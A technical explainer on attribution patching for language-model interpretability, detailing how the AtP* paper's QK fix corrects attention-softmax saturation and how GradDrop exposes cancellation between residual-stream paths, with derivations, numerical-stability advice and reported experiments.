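# Correcting attribution patching for attention saturation and cancellation

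## Attribution patching and the two errors to be corrected

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal component of a neural network contributes to a particular output. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher can test components one at a time, by changing each one and rerunning the network, but a large language model has far too many components for that. Attribution patching replaces these tests with a single approximate calculation based on gradients. This calculation has two typical errors that make an important component look unimportant.

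Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work he began at Anthropic, introduced the method for language models and described one of the two errors. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, March 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that Nanda co-wrote, tested the method systematically, named both errors and proposed a correction for each. AtP stands for attribution patching, and AtP\* is the version with both corrections. Before either paper, other researchers had used similar gradient estimates to decide which parts of a network to prune.

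### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. A change in one component's output can therefore reach the final prediction by many routes, either straight along the stream or through any later layer that responds to it.

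Layers come in two types. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of the residual stream there. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores $s_j$ for one query into attention weights

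$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, and a last linear map carries the result back to the residual stream.

The other type is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It maps the residual stream to a longer vector, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry, and maps the result back. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so neurons make up most of a model's components.

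A forward pass runs the network from prompt to output. A backward pass starts from one number computed from the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to get the derivative of that number with respect to everything used to compute it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the network's weights, while attribution patching uses those with respect to its activations, the values its components take on a given prompt.

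### Activation patching, the exact test

Activation patching needs two prompts. The behaviour of interest occurs on the clean prompt, and a contrasting noise prompt supplies replacement activations. In one pair that Kramár and colleagues used, the clean prompt contains "Barcelona" and the correct continuation is "Spain". The noise prompt has the same form but contains "Beijing" instead.

The experimenter also has to choose the units to patch, called nodes, and a metric $\mathcal{L}$ that turns the model's output into one number. Kramár and colleagues treated the query, key, value and output of each attention head as four nodes and each MLP neuron as another, with a separate copy of every node at each token position. Their metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token. A common alternative is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer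 and a wrong one.

The procedure is then short. Run the model on the noise prompt and save its activations. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one node with its saved value from the noise prompt, and let everything downstream recompute. The effect of the node is the change in the metric:

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

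Here $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $n(x)$ is the node's activation on that prompt, and "do" marks the overwriting. If patching a head makes Spain much less probable, the head carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. A head that encodes only features common to both prompts, such as being in English, has nearly the same activation on each, so patching it has little effect.

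One can also patch in the other direction, from the clean prompt into the noise prompt, as Nanda did in his original post. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions measure different things. Patching noise into the clean run finds activations that the behaviour needs, while patching clean activations into the noise run finds activations that are enough to restore it. If either of two heads suffices for the right answer, overwriting one in the clean run changes nothing, so activation patching gives an effect of zero for a head that most people would call relevant. No correction to attribution patching can fix this, because attribution patching is an approximation to activation patching. Unless stated otherwise, patches below go from the noise prompt into the clean run.

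Activation patching takes a lot of compute. The two initial runs can be reused for every node, but each node then needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, and a hundred times as many to average over a hundred pairs.

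### The gradient estimate

Hold everything about the clean run fixed except the activation of one node. The metric is then a function $f$ of that activation alone. Write $a$ for the node's clean value and $a + \delta$ for its value on the noise prompt, so that the true effect is $f(a+\delta) - f(a)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$f(a+\delta) = f(a) + \delta^{\top} \nabla f(a) + \text{terms of second order and higher}.$$

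Subtracting $f(a)$ and dropping the higher terms leaves the attribution patching estimate:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

This is the distance the activation moves, multiplied by the slope of the metric at the starting point. If $f$ were a straight line, the estimate would be exact. The error comes from curvature between the two endpoints. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of it to the network downstream of the patched node.

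Attribution patching needs three passes to cover every node in the model. A forward pass on the noise prompt gives the replacement values, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives the original values, and a backward pass from the clean metric gives the gradients. The nodes can share these passes because every gradient is taken on the same unpatched clean run. Activation patching needs a separate run for each node because overwriting each one puts the network into a different state. After the three passes, attribution patching needs only a subtraction and a dot product per node, which take negligible compute.

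Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes. His example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible experimenter would patch large blocks first and subdivide only those that matter.

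In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 Small, the approximation was good for small nodes such as head outputs, queries, keys and values, and bad for large ones such as the entire residual stream at a position. Accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated with measured effects in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and found no significant correlation (Pearson's r was 0.089). Someone working with an unfamiliar architecture should probably check the estimates on a sample of nodes before relying on them.

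An average over many prompt pairs needs one more decision. Kramár and colleagues define a node's true contribution as the size of its average effect, $c(n) = |\mathbb{E}[I(n)]|$, but they estimate it by taking absolute values first and averaging afterwards:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n)|\,\big]$$

For example, suppose a node's true effects on two prompt pairs are +1.0 and −0.4, which average 0.3, and the rough estimates are +0.6 and −0.6. Averaging the signed estimates gives zero, so the node disappears from the ranking. Averaging their absolute values gives 0.6, which is too high but keeps the node in the ranking. The use of absolute values follows *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* by Syed, Rager and Conmy, which applied attribution patching to the connections between components. Kramár and colleagues report that effects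 of opposite sign are frequent across a set of prompts, though they did not measure how many nodes would be missed without the absolute values. The drawback of using absolute values is that a node whose true effects average to zero will rank too high.

### Saturation and cancellation

Saturation arises mainly in the attention softmax. When an attention weight is very close to 0 or 1, a small change in the score hardly changes the weight, so the gradient through it to the query and key is almost zero. But a patch can change the score by a large amount. For example, a head might put nearly all its attention on one name in the clean prompt, but nearly all of it on another name if its query came from the noise prompt. Activation patching measures the full effect of this shift. Attribution patching multiplies the large change in the query by a gradient of nearly zero, and so ranks the head's query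 much lower.

The closer an attention weight is to its limit, the more the score has to change before the weight changes noticeably. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the required change as about $\log(1/\alpha)$ for a small weight $\alpha$. The problem also occurs outside contrived cases. On the Barcelona prompts, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys in Pythia-12B that had large true effects but low estimated ranks, and for many of these the patch changed some attention weight substantially.

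Saturation can also make the estimate too large. This happens when the weight is in the steep middle of its range on the clean prompt and the patch drives it to a limit, because the straight line continues past where the true curve levels off. Nanda mentions both cases in his post but worries much less about the overestimate.

Cancellation needs no flat region anywhere. It comes from the many routes through the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues split a node's total effect into a direct part, which travels straight along the stream to the output, and an indirect part, which passes through later layers:

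$$I(n) = I^{\text{direct}}(n) + I^{\text{indirect}}(n)$$

The two parts can have opposite signs. One known reason is that later heads sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the compensation made up about 70% of the loss. If the two parts nearly balance, the total is a small difference between large numbers. The gradient estimate of the indirect part is usually off by some modest percentage, because the later layers are nonlinear. A modest percentage of a large number can be as big as the whole difference, and by bad luck it can shrink the estimated total to a tiny fraction of the true one. The true total may still be large by the standards of other nodes. (The word "cancellation" from here on means this balance of paths within one prompt pair. The averaging of opposite signs over different pairs is a separate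 matter, and absolute values already deal with it.)

The same imbalance can also make an estimate too large. Nanda noticed this with the backup heads of GPT-2 Small, which take over when another head fails. He expected attribution patching to rate such redundant heads as important even when the model compensates perfectly for a real patch, and he thought this might be an advantage.

### Why a missed node costs more than a false alarm

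A false negative is a node with a large effect that the estimate ranks low, and a false positive is a node with a small effect that it ranks high. False negatives are worse when the ranking is used, as it normally is, to choose which nodes to patch for real, starting from the top. Patching a false positive takes one forward pass and reveals its true effect, so the experimenter can discard it. A false negative may be ranked 50,000th, too low for anyone to check. The only sure way to find it is to keep patching down the list, which is the sweep that attribution patching was supposed to replace.

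Nanda made this argument in his first post, and Kramár and colleagues built their evaluation on it. They compare how much computation each method needs to find the nodes with the largest true effects. This tests how well the methods rank nodes, but they present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the measured ones.

Large numbers of false positives can also cause misses, though. An experimenter who can run only 1,000 patches will miss an important node at rank 1,500, whether its own estimate was too low or 600 other estimates were too high. A correction that raises estimates indiscriminately can therefore create new misses while fixing old ones.

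Some analyses also use the estimated values themselves and never patch most of the nodes, for example when the goal is to find each component's average effect over thousands of prompts. Overestimates are then as harmful as underestimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) is aimed at this use and scores an estimate by its mean absolute error over all components, including those with small effects.

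## Recomputing the attention softmax for queries and keys

Suppose that an attention head reads mostly from one earlier token, and a patch replaces that token's key and nothing else. The scores of the other tokens stay where they were, so the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. The weight on token $t$ is

$$a_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u_t}}, \qquad u_t = s_t - \log\sum_{j\neq t} e^{s_j}.$$

The quantity $u_t$ is the logit, or log-odds, of the weight. It measures the token's own score relative to all the others combined. A new key changes only $s_t$, so $u_t$ changes by the same amount.

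Suppose the logit is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after the patch. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is $a_t(1-a_t) \approx 0.0025$, and multiplying it by the logit change of −8 gives a predicted change of only −0.020. If the metric has a gradient of 1.5 with respect to this weight and zero with respect to the others, AtP estimates the key's effect as about −0.03. Using the true change in the weight would give about −1.32.

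The QK fix of Kramár and colleagues uses the true change. It recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, and multiplies the resulting change in the attention weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. Everything after the attention weights still gets the linear approximation. The sigmoid shows when this matters:

| Logit before and after the patch | True change in weight | Change predicted by the gradient |
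|---|---|---|
| 6 → −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −7 → 1 | +0.730 | +0.007 |
| 0 → 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 |
| 0.5 → 1 | +0.109 | +0.118 |

In the first two rows, the weight starts saturated and the gradient misses nearly all of the change. In the third row, the gradient overestimates the change, predicting a rise of 2 although no attention weight can exceed 1. Recomputing the softmax corrects this too, so it should remove some false positives along with the false negatives. In the last row, the weight starts in the middle of its range and moves only a little, so plain AtP is good enough.

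### Queries

Queries are the easy case. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and cache the queries of every head.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and cache the keys and the attention weights.
3. Run the backward pass from the clean metric, as in plain AtP, and keep the gradient with respect to the attention weights.
4. Take the dot products of the noise queries with the clean keys, and apply the model's usual scaling, causal mask and softmax.
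5. Subtract the clean attention weights.
6. Multiply each difference by the gradient on that weight, and sum over the keys.

Write $a_{ij}$ for the weight that the query at position $i$ puts on the key at position $j$, and $g_{ij} = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a_{ij}$ for its gradient in the clean run. The corrected estimate for the query at position $i$ is then

$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \sum_j \left(a_{ij}^{\text{patch}} - a_{ij}\right) g_{ij}.$$

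Activation patching changes one query at a time, but step 4 can process all the noise queries of a head together because the query at position $i$ affects only the weights in row $i$ of the attention matrix. One matrix product and one softmax per head give the same weights as $T$ separate patches, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

Some experimenters replace the query with zero or with its average over many prompts, instead of taking the replacement from a noise prompt. Kramár and colleagues note that the correction still applies in these cases.

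### Keys

Keys take more work because many queries read the same key. Under a causal mask, the key at position $t$ is visible to the query at its own position and to every later one, and a patch changes the attention weights of all of them. The estimate adds up their contributions:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(k_t) = \sum_{i \geq t}\,\sum_j \left(a_{ij}^{(t)} - a_{ij}\right) g_{ij},$$

where $a_{ij}^{(t)}$ is the weight after replacing key $t$ alone.

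The obvious method patches the $T$ keys one at a time. For each key, it recomputes the softmax for up to $T$ queries, each with up to $T$ weights, so the number of operations grows as $T^3$. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, $T^3$ is about a billion per head, while $T^2$ is about a million. Patching all the keys at once, as with the queries, would give the wrong answer, because each query's softmax would then be computed entirely from noise keys, when the patch should change only one key.

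Computing the new scores takes little compute, because a single matrix product of the clean queries with the noise keys gives the score for every query–key pair. Only the softmax combines scores from different keys, and Kramár and colleagues found a faster way to recompute it.

Take one query and drop its index. Replacing key $t$ changes the score $s_t$ and leaves the others alone. For any two other tokens $j$ and $k$, the ratio of their weights is $a_j/a_k = e^{s_j - s_k}$, which does not involve $s_t$. The other weights therefore keep their proportions. Before the patch they sum to $1-a_t$, and afterwards they sum to $1-a_t'$, so each of them must scale by the same factor:

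$$a_j' = a_j\,\frac{1-a_t'}{1-a_t} \qquad (j \neq t).$$

Subtracting $a_j$ from both sides gives

$$a_j' - a_j = -c_t\,a_j, \qquad c_t = \frac{a_t' - a_t}{1 - a_t}.$$

For token $t$ itself, rearranging the definition of $c_t$ gives $a_t' - a_t = c_t(1-a_t)$. Both cases fit into one line. If $e_t$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere, then

$$a' - a = c_t\,(e_t - a).$$

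The change in the attention weights is a single number times a vector already known from the clean run. For example, if three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the patch lowers the first to 0.1, then $c_t = -0.4/0.5 = -0.8$, and the formula gives changes of −0.4, +0.24 and +0.16. The new weights are 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36, so the second token still has 1.5 times the weight of the third.

The new weight $a_t'$ comes from the sigmoid, because the logit of the weight shifts by the change in the score:

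$$a_t' = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{a_t}{1-a_t} + s_t' - s_t\right).$$

Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient gives this query's contribution to the estimate for key $t$:

$$r_t = c_t\,(g_t - b), \qquad b = \sum_j a_j g_j.$$

The sum $b$ is the same for every key, so the algorithm computes it once per query. After that, each query–key pair takes a fixed number of operations, so the work is proportional to $T$ for each query and to $T^2$ for each head. The algorithm makes no approximations beyond those in the naive method, so the two should agree up to rounding error.

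### Overflow and lost digits

In the opening example, $c_t$ is −0.878/0.0025, or about −355, while $g_t - b$ is 0.0037. Their product is −1.32, as it should be. But multiplying a very large number by a very small one is numerically risky, and the risk grows as the weight becomes more saturated. Since saturated weights are the reason for using the fix, an implementation has to handle them well.

The pseudocode of Kramár and colleagues takes several precautions:

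- It works with logarithms of the attention weights and subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials.
- For the token with the largest weight, it computes the logit directly from the scores, as that token's score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others. Computing it from the weight itself would require $1-a_t$, which loses its digits when $a_t$ is close to 1.
- It gets the new log weight from a log-sigmoid function instead of taking the logarithm of a sigmoid that may have rounded to zero.
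- It computes $c_t$ by one of two formulas, depending on whether the patch raises or lowers the weight. Each formula avoids the exponential that could overflow in that case.

The subtraction $g_t - b$ is still vulnerable to rounding error, because $b$ is almost equal to $g_t$ when nearly all the attention is on token $t$. If the clean logit in the opening example is 20 instead of 6, the clean weight rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Then $b$ is exactly 1.5, the same as $g_t$, so the difference and the estimate are both zero. This is the false negative that the fix was supposed to remove. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the weight rounds to 1 once the logit passes about 6.2.

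A small rearrangement avoids this. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, derive exact formulas for changes to attention and give a version that compares token $t$ with the average of the other tokens. Applied to the gradients, it reads

$$r_t = (a_t' - a_t)\,(g_t - \bar g_{-t}), \qquad \bar g_{-t} = \frac{\sum_{j\neq t} a_j g_j}{1-a_t}.$$

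This equals $c_t(g_t-b)$ exactly, but the factor of $1-a_t$ has been cancelled algebraically, so it doesn't have to be cancelled numerically. In the example, the result is −0.878 × 1.5. For a token that dominates the attention, Huang and colleagues compute the average with a separate softmax over the other tokens. This adds little work because at most one token per query can hold more than half the attention.

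They also recommend calculating the difference $a_t'-a_t$ with the function expm1, which computes $e^x-1$ accurately for small $x$. This helps when the patch barely changes the attention weight, because direct subtraction would then lose most of the significant digits.

The easiest way to test an implementation is to compare the naive cubic method with the fast one on a prompt of ten or twenty tokens. Huang and colleagues similarly checked their formulas against a direct recomputation of attention, and the largest discrepancy in 64-bit arithmetic was about $10^{-14}$. The test should include at least one strongly saturated head, since a bug in how the code handles saturated weights may not show up anywhere else.

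### Cost, storage and fused kernels

Kramár and colleagues estimate that the query step takes about as much compute as the attention computation in one forward pass, and that the key step takes no more than that. A forward pass also computes the MLP layers, so correcting all queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of compute. This raises the total from about four forward passes for plain AtP to less than six. The fix needs no second backward pass because the one in plain AtP already produces the gradient on the attention weights.

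The measured time could be somewhat longer than this count of arithmetic operations implies, because the key algorithm consists largely of logarithms and exponentials on $T \times T$ matrices, which usually run slower per operation on a GPU than matrix products do.

Memory can be a bigger problem. The implementation needs the queries and keys from both prompts, which grow in proportion to prompt length. It also needs the clean scores, the clean attention weights and the gradients on those weights, which grow with the square of prompt length. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so storing one $T\times T$ matrix per head in a 16-bit format takes about 2 GB for a 1,024-token prompt and about 137 GB for an 8,192-token prompt. An implementation can avoid holding all these matrices at once by applying the fix to each layer as the backward pass reaches it and then discarding that layer's matrices.

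Many models compute attention with a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, a single GPU routine that combines the softmax with the averaging of the values. *Attn-QAT* (2026), a paper on training attention in 4-bit arithmetic, explains that FlashAttention does not save the full matrix of attention weights in the forward pass. FlashAttention processes the scores in tiles, then recomputes the weights in the backward pass from the scores and a normalising constant. An experimenter therefore cannot read the weights or their gradients from the kernel.

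One way out is to switch to the ordinary, unfused version of attention, often under the name "eager". Huang and colleagues used it for their experiments on token positions. The alternative is to reconstruct the missing quantities. A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value at position $j$. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that output, then by the chain rule

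$$g_{ij} = v_j^{\top} G_i.$$

So the gradient on an attention weight is the dot product of a value with the gradient on the head's output. Huang and colleagues use the equivalent formula one step later, after the head's output projection. Both the values and $G_i$ are available with a fused kernel.

Substituting this into the query formula gives a simpler way to write the fix:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \left(o_i^{\text{patch}} - o_i\right)^{\top} G_i.$$

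The experimenter therefore doesn't need to reconstruct the attention weights for queries. They can run the fused kernel again with noise queries, clean keys and clean values, subtract the clean output, and take the dot product with $G_i$. The key algorithm requires individual weights, but it can rebuild them in tiles and add up the contributions tile by tile. The sum $b$ for each query is then $o_i^{\top} G_i$.

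In models with grouped-query attention, several query heads share a single key head, so patching the shared key changes the attention weights in all of them. The estimate for that key has to sum over every query head in the group as well as over positions.

Anyone using existing code should check which algorithm it uses for keys. Zhang and Wang note that AtP\* has no official implementation. An unofficial PyTorch version of Kramár and colleagues' method lists the QK fix and the fast key algorithm as separate items, so a program that offers the fix may still use the cubic method for keys. The difference hardly matters on a short prompt.

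### The test on Pythia-12B

The main evidence for the QK fix comes from a comparison Kramár and colleagues ran on Pythia-12B in 2024, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They measured the true effect of every attention node by activation patching, then plotted each node's true rank against its rank under plain AtP, AtP with the QK fix, and AtP with both the QK fix and GradDrop, their correction for cancellation. The QK fix removed a large part of the false negatives that plain AtP produced among queries and keys. GradDrop reduced them further, but most of the improvement came from the QK fix.

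The result is convincing for this case because the comparison is with real patching of every node. But it covers one model and one prompt pair, and the plots do not give a count of the nodes the fix recovered. Kramár and colleagues also ran experiments on sets of prompt pairs and again found that AtP did well on attention nodes, especially with the QK fix. For that setting, they recommend the QK fix without GradDrop.

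Some of the results that later papers report for AtP\*, or for new methods compared with AtP, have little bearing on the QK fix. Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP\* and found that it lowered the error on attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. However, they patched head outputs, and the QK fix as Kramár and colleagues define it changes only the estimates for queries and keys. They also describe AtP\* as linearising the softmax in the backward pass, whereas the original avoids doing so. Their result therefore does not test the QK fix, though it may be informative about the version they wrote.

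*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares its own predictor with AtP and states that its AtP baseline includes neither the QK fix nor GradDrop. Its interventions replace MLP blocks in mixture-of-experts models, where a router chooses among several such blocks, so the QK fix would not have applied to them directly. In a study that patches queries or keys, though, outperforming plain AtP would not be enough to show that a new method improves on the 2024 version.

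Huang and colleagues provide a more relevant test, although they did not set out to evaluate the QK fix. Like the fix, their predictor computes the change in attention exactly and then applies one gradient from the unpatched run. They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. In 92,160 edits, they rotated some keys as if the tokens had moved by 16 or 128 positions, reran the model, and measured the change in the gap between two answers. Their predictor had an average error 74% to 83% lower than a fully linear one and predicted the sign of the change correctly about 95% to 97% of the time.

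The size of that gain probably does not carry over to ordinary patching. The linear version approximated both the rotation and the softmax, and some rotations were far too large for a linear approximation. With ordinary patching, the noise key is already known, so only the softmax needs correcting.

How much the fix changes an estimate depends on how far the patch shifts the attention. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from linearising the softmax. For a single query with fixed values it is

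$$|\text{error}| \leq \mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, a')\;\max_j |g_j - b|,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,a') = \sum_j a_j \log(a_j/a_j')$ measures how much the attention weights have changed. In the opening example the bound is about 3.15 and the actual error is 1.29. The bound explains why small shifts in attention are harmless, but it saves little or no work, because calculating it requires the new attention weights. Once those are available, one might as well use them in the estimate.

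### What stays linear

The QK fix removes the error in one step of the computation. The estimate still assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly to the head's new output. The rotation experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. The change in attention was exact, so apart from rounding, all the remaining error came from later layers. That error averaged 49% to 64% of the size of the measured effects on the three tasks. An error of this size is compatible with getting the sign right 95% of the time, and the estimates may be good enough for a ranking, but they are a poor basis for reporting effect sizes.

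The remaining error also grows with the size of the change. In another experiment on the same model, Huang and colleagues replaced the keys and values of a few tokens, partly or completely, with those from a second prompt. The average error rose 45-fold, from 0.00017 at a tenth of the full replacement to 0.0078 at the full replacement.

Saturation in a later layer can still distort the estimates for earlier nodes. Suppose a head in layer 5 writes something that a saturated head in layer 20 uses to form its query. Recomputing the softmax improves the estimate for the layer-20 query but not for the layer-5 head's output, because the gradient still has to pass backwards through the layer-20 softmax, where it is almost zero. The same problem affects a neuron whose main effect is to redirect attention in a later layer. Extending the fix to the edges between nodes addresses part of this problem,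 and other methods change the gradient of the softmax to improve the estimates for every earlier node.

Value and output nodes keep their plain AtP estimates. This is reasonable for a value because the attention weights in its own head do not depend on it, so the head's output is a linear function of the value and the gradient is exact up to that point. An output node comes after the softmax. Any error in these estimates comes from later in the network.

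A different problem arises when an experimenter replaces a token's key and value together. Suppose that the token has an attention weight of 0.002 on the clean prompt and 0.9 with the new key. Patching only the value has almost no effect, since the head hardly reads it. Patching only the key makes the head read the old value. With both patches the head reads the new value at a weight of 0.9, and adding the two separate estimates misses nearly all of that. Huang and colleagues write the missing part of the head's output as

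$$C_{KV} = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,(v_j' - v_j).$$

The experiments measuring the importance of $C_{KV}$ covered six combinations of model, task and layer, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. The baseline added the estimate for the key, already corrected for the softmax, to the estimate for the value. Including $C_{KV}$ lowered the average error by between 89% and 99.6%. In two of the six settings, the baseline was worse than predicting no effect.

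This affects anyone who adds the key and value scores to get a token's importance. For that sum, the estimate should use the head's output recomputed with the new key and the new value together. A ranking that treats keys and values as separate nodes is unaffected, because activation patching then changes only one of them at a time.

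## Dropping gradients layer by layer to expose cancellation

The QK fix corrects only the softmax that directly follows a query or key. Cancellation occurs when a node's effects along different routes offset each other, so it can affect any node that acts through later layers. To correct for it, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which leaves the forward passes unchanged but repeats the backward pass, removing a different layer's gradient each time. This disrupts the balance between the routes.

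### The gradient as a sum over paths

Suppose the layers are numbered from 1 to $L$ and a node is in layer $m$. Each later layer $\ell$ adds its output to the residual stream, so a small change $v$ in the stream before the layer becomes $(I + J_\ell)\,v$ after it. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of the change that goes straight along the stream, and $J_\ell$, the matrix of the layer's derivatives on the clean prompt, accounts for the part that goes through the layer.

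Let $w$ be the change that the patch writes into the stream, to first order, with all token positions stacked into one vector. Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream after the last layer. The AtP estimate is then

$$\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n) = g^{\top}(I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{m+1})\,w.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every way of choosing either $I$ or $J_\ell$ from each of them. Each term is a path from the node to the output, and the set $s$ of later layers it passes through identifies it:

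$$\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \sum_{s \,\subseteq\, \{m+1,\dots,L\}} \hat I^{\,s}(n).$$

With two later layers A and B, there are four paths to the output: direct, through A, through B, and through A and then B. The direct path corresponds to the empty set of later layers. The terms for the other three paths make up the indirect part of the estimate.

The number of paths doubles with each later layer, so nobody computes them one by one. But we can easily delete all the paths through layer $\ell$ by replacing $I + J_\ell$ with $I$, which removes every term that contains $J_\ell$ and leaves the other terms unchanged.

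True effects don't split up this neatly, because a nonlinear layer's response to one path depends on what arrives along the others. The direct effect is still exactly defined as the change in the metric when the experimenter patches the node and holds the output of every later layer at its clean value. The indirect effect is the rest of the total effect. An MLP neuron at any position before the last has no direct effect, since the model computes its prediction from the last position and only attention can move information there.

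### The procedure

GradDrop works as follows:

1. Run the two forward passes of plain AtP, and keep the intermediate activations of the clean run.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$. Run the backward pass from the clean metric, but set the gradient on that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero.
3. Multiply the resulting gradients by the activation differences as usual. This gives a new estimate $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for every node in the model.
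4. Take the absolute value of each estimate and add it to a running total for that node.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer.
6. Average over the $L$ layers and multiply by $L/(L-1)$.

Dividing by $L$ and then multiplying by $L/(L-1)$ is the same as dividing by $L-1$, so the score is

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP+GD}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|\right],$$

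where the expectation averages over prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues describe GradDrop as dropout on the backward pass, but it involves no randomness. It drops each layer exactly once.

Rescaling by $L/(L-1)$ compensates for the estimate at the node's own layer, $\ell = m$, which is always zero because zeroing the gradient there cuts every path out of the node. If a node has a direct effect of 0.5 and no indirect effect, the other $L-1$ estimates are all 0.5, so the plain average is $0.5(L-1)/L$ and rescaling brings it back to 0.5. A node that acts only through one later layer has a second zero estimate, so even after rescaling its score is $(L-2)/(L-1)$ of the AtP estimate, which is 80% with 6 layers and 97% with 36.

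Step 2 needs a hook on the layer's output before it is added to the residual stream, because a hook on the stream after the addition would also cut the direct path of every earlier node. Zeroing the gradient on a layer's output has the same result as holding that output at its clean value, so each $\hat I_\ell(n)$ approximates the result of patching the node while freezing layer $\ell$ and then measuring the metric. Running this experiment for a few nodes with small activation differences is a good test of an implementation.

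The method also depends on what counts as a layer. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of each block run in parallel on the same input, so a head cannot affect the MLP in its own block. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention, and its input includes the heads' output. Dropping such a block as a whole removes both a head's path through that MLP and the head's direct path, so any cancellation between the two stays hidden. Treating attention and MLP as separate layers solves this but doubles the number of backward passes.

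### A worked example

Suppose a node in layer 2 of a six-layer model has a direct effect of 1.00. Its only indirect effect goes through layer 4 and is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. The gradient overestimates the response of layer 4 by 11% and puts the indirect effect at −0.999. Plain AtP then estimates the total as 0.001, a hundredth of its true size. The six backward passes of GradDrop give:

| Layer dropped | Paths that remain | Estimate |
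|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | 0.001 |
| 2 (the node's own) | none | 0 |
| 3 | both | 0.001 |
| 4 | direct only | 1.000 |
| 5 | both | 0.001 |
| 6 | both | 0.001 |

The absolute values sum to 1.004, and dividing by 5 gives about 0.20. In a model with 36 layers, 34 of the estimates would be 0.001, one would be 1.000 and one would be zero. The sum would be 1.034, and dividing by 35 gives about 0.03.

So GradDrop raises the node's score 200-fold in the 6-layer model and 30-fold in the 36-layer model. The node moves up the ranking in both, perhaps far enough for the experimenter to patch it. But the score is a poor estimate of the node's effect. It is twice the true value in the 6-layer model and less than a third of it in the 36-layer model, although the node does exactly the same thing in both. The score also has no sign, because GradDrop takes absolute values before averaging.

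Averaging dilutes the signal in deep models because it combines one informative estimate with dozens of others. For a node like this one, the score is roughly the direct effect divided by $L-1$. With 36 layers, the experimenter will check the node only if its hidden direct effect is at least about 35 times their lowest score for checking. Using the largest of the $L$ estimates instead of their average would avoid the dilution, but any node with a large direct effect would then rank high, even if later layers really cancel most of it.

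GradDrop also raises near-zero estimates that are correct. If the true indirect effect in the example were −0.999, the true total would be 0.001, and GradDrop would still give 0.20 or 0.03. By the standard of activation patching, such a node is a false positive. Some researchers may want to find it anyway. Kramár and colleagues expect GradDrop to help somewhat when later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, because one of its terms leaves out the compensating layer.

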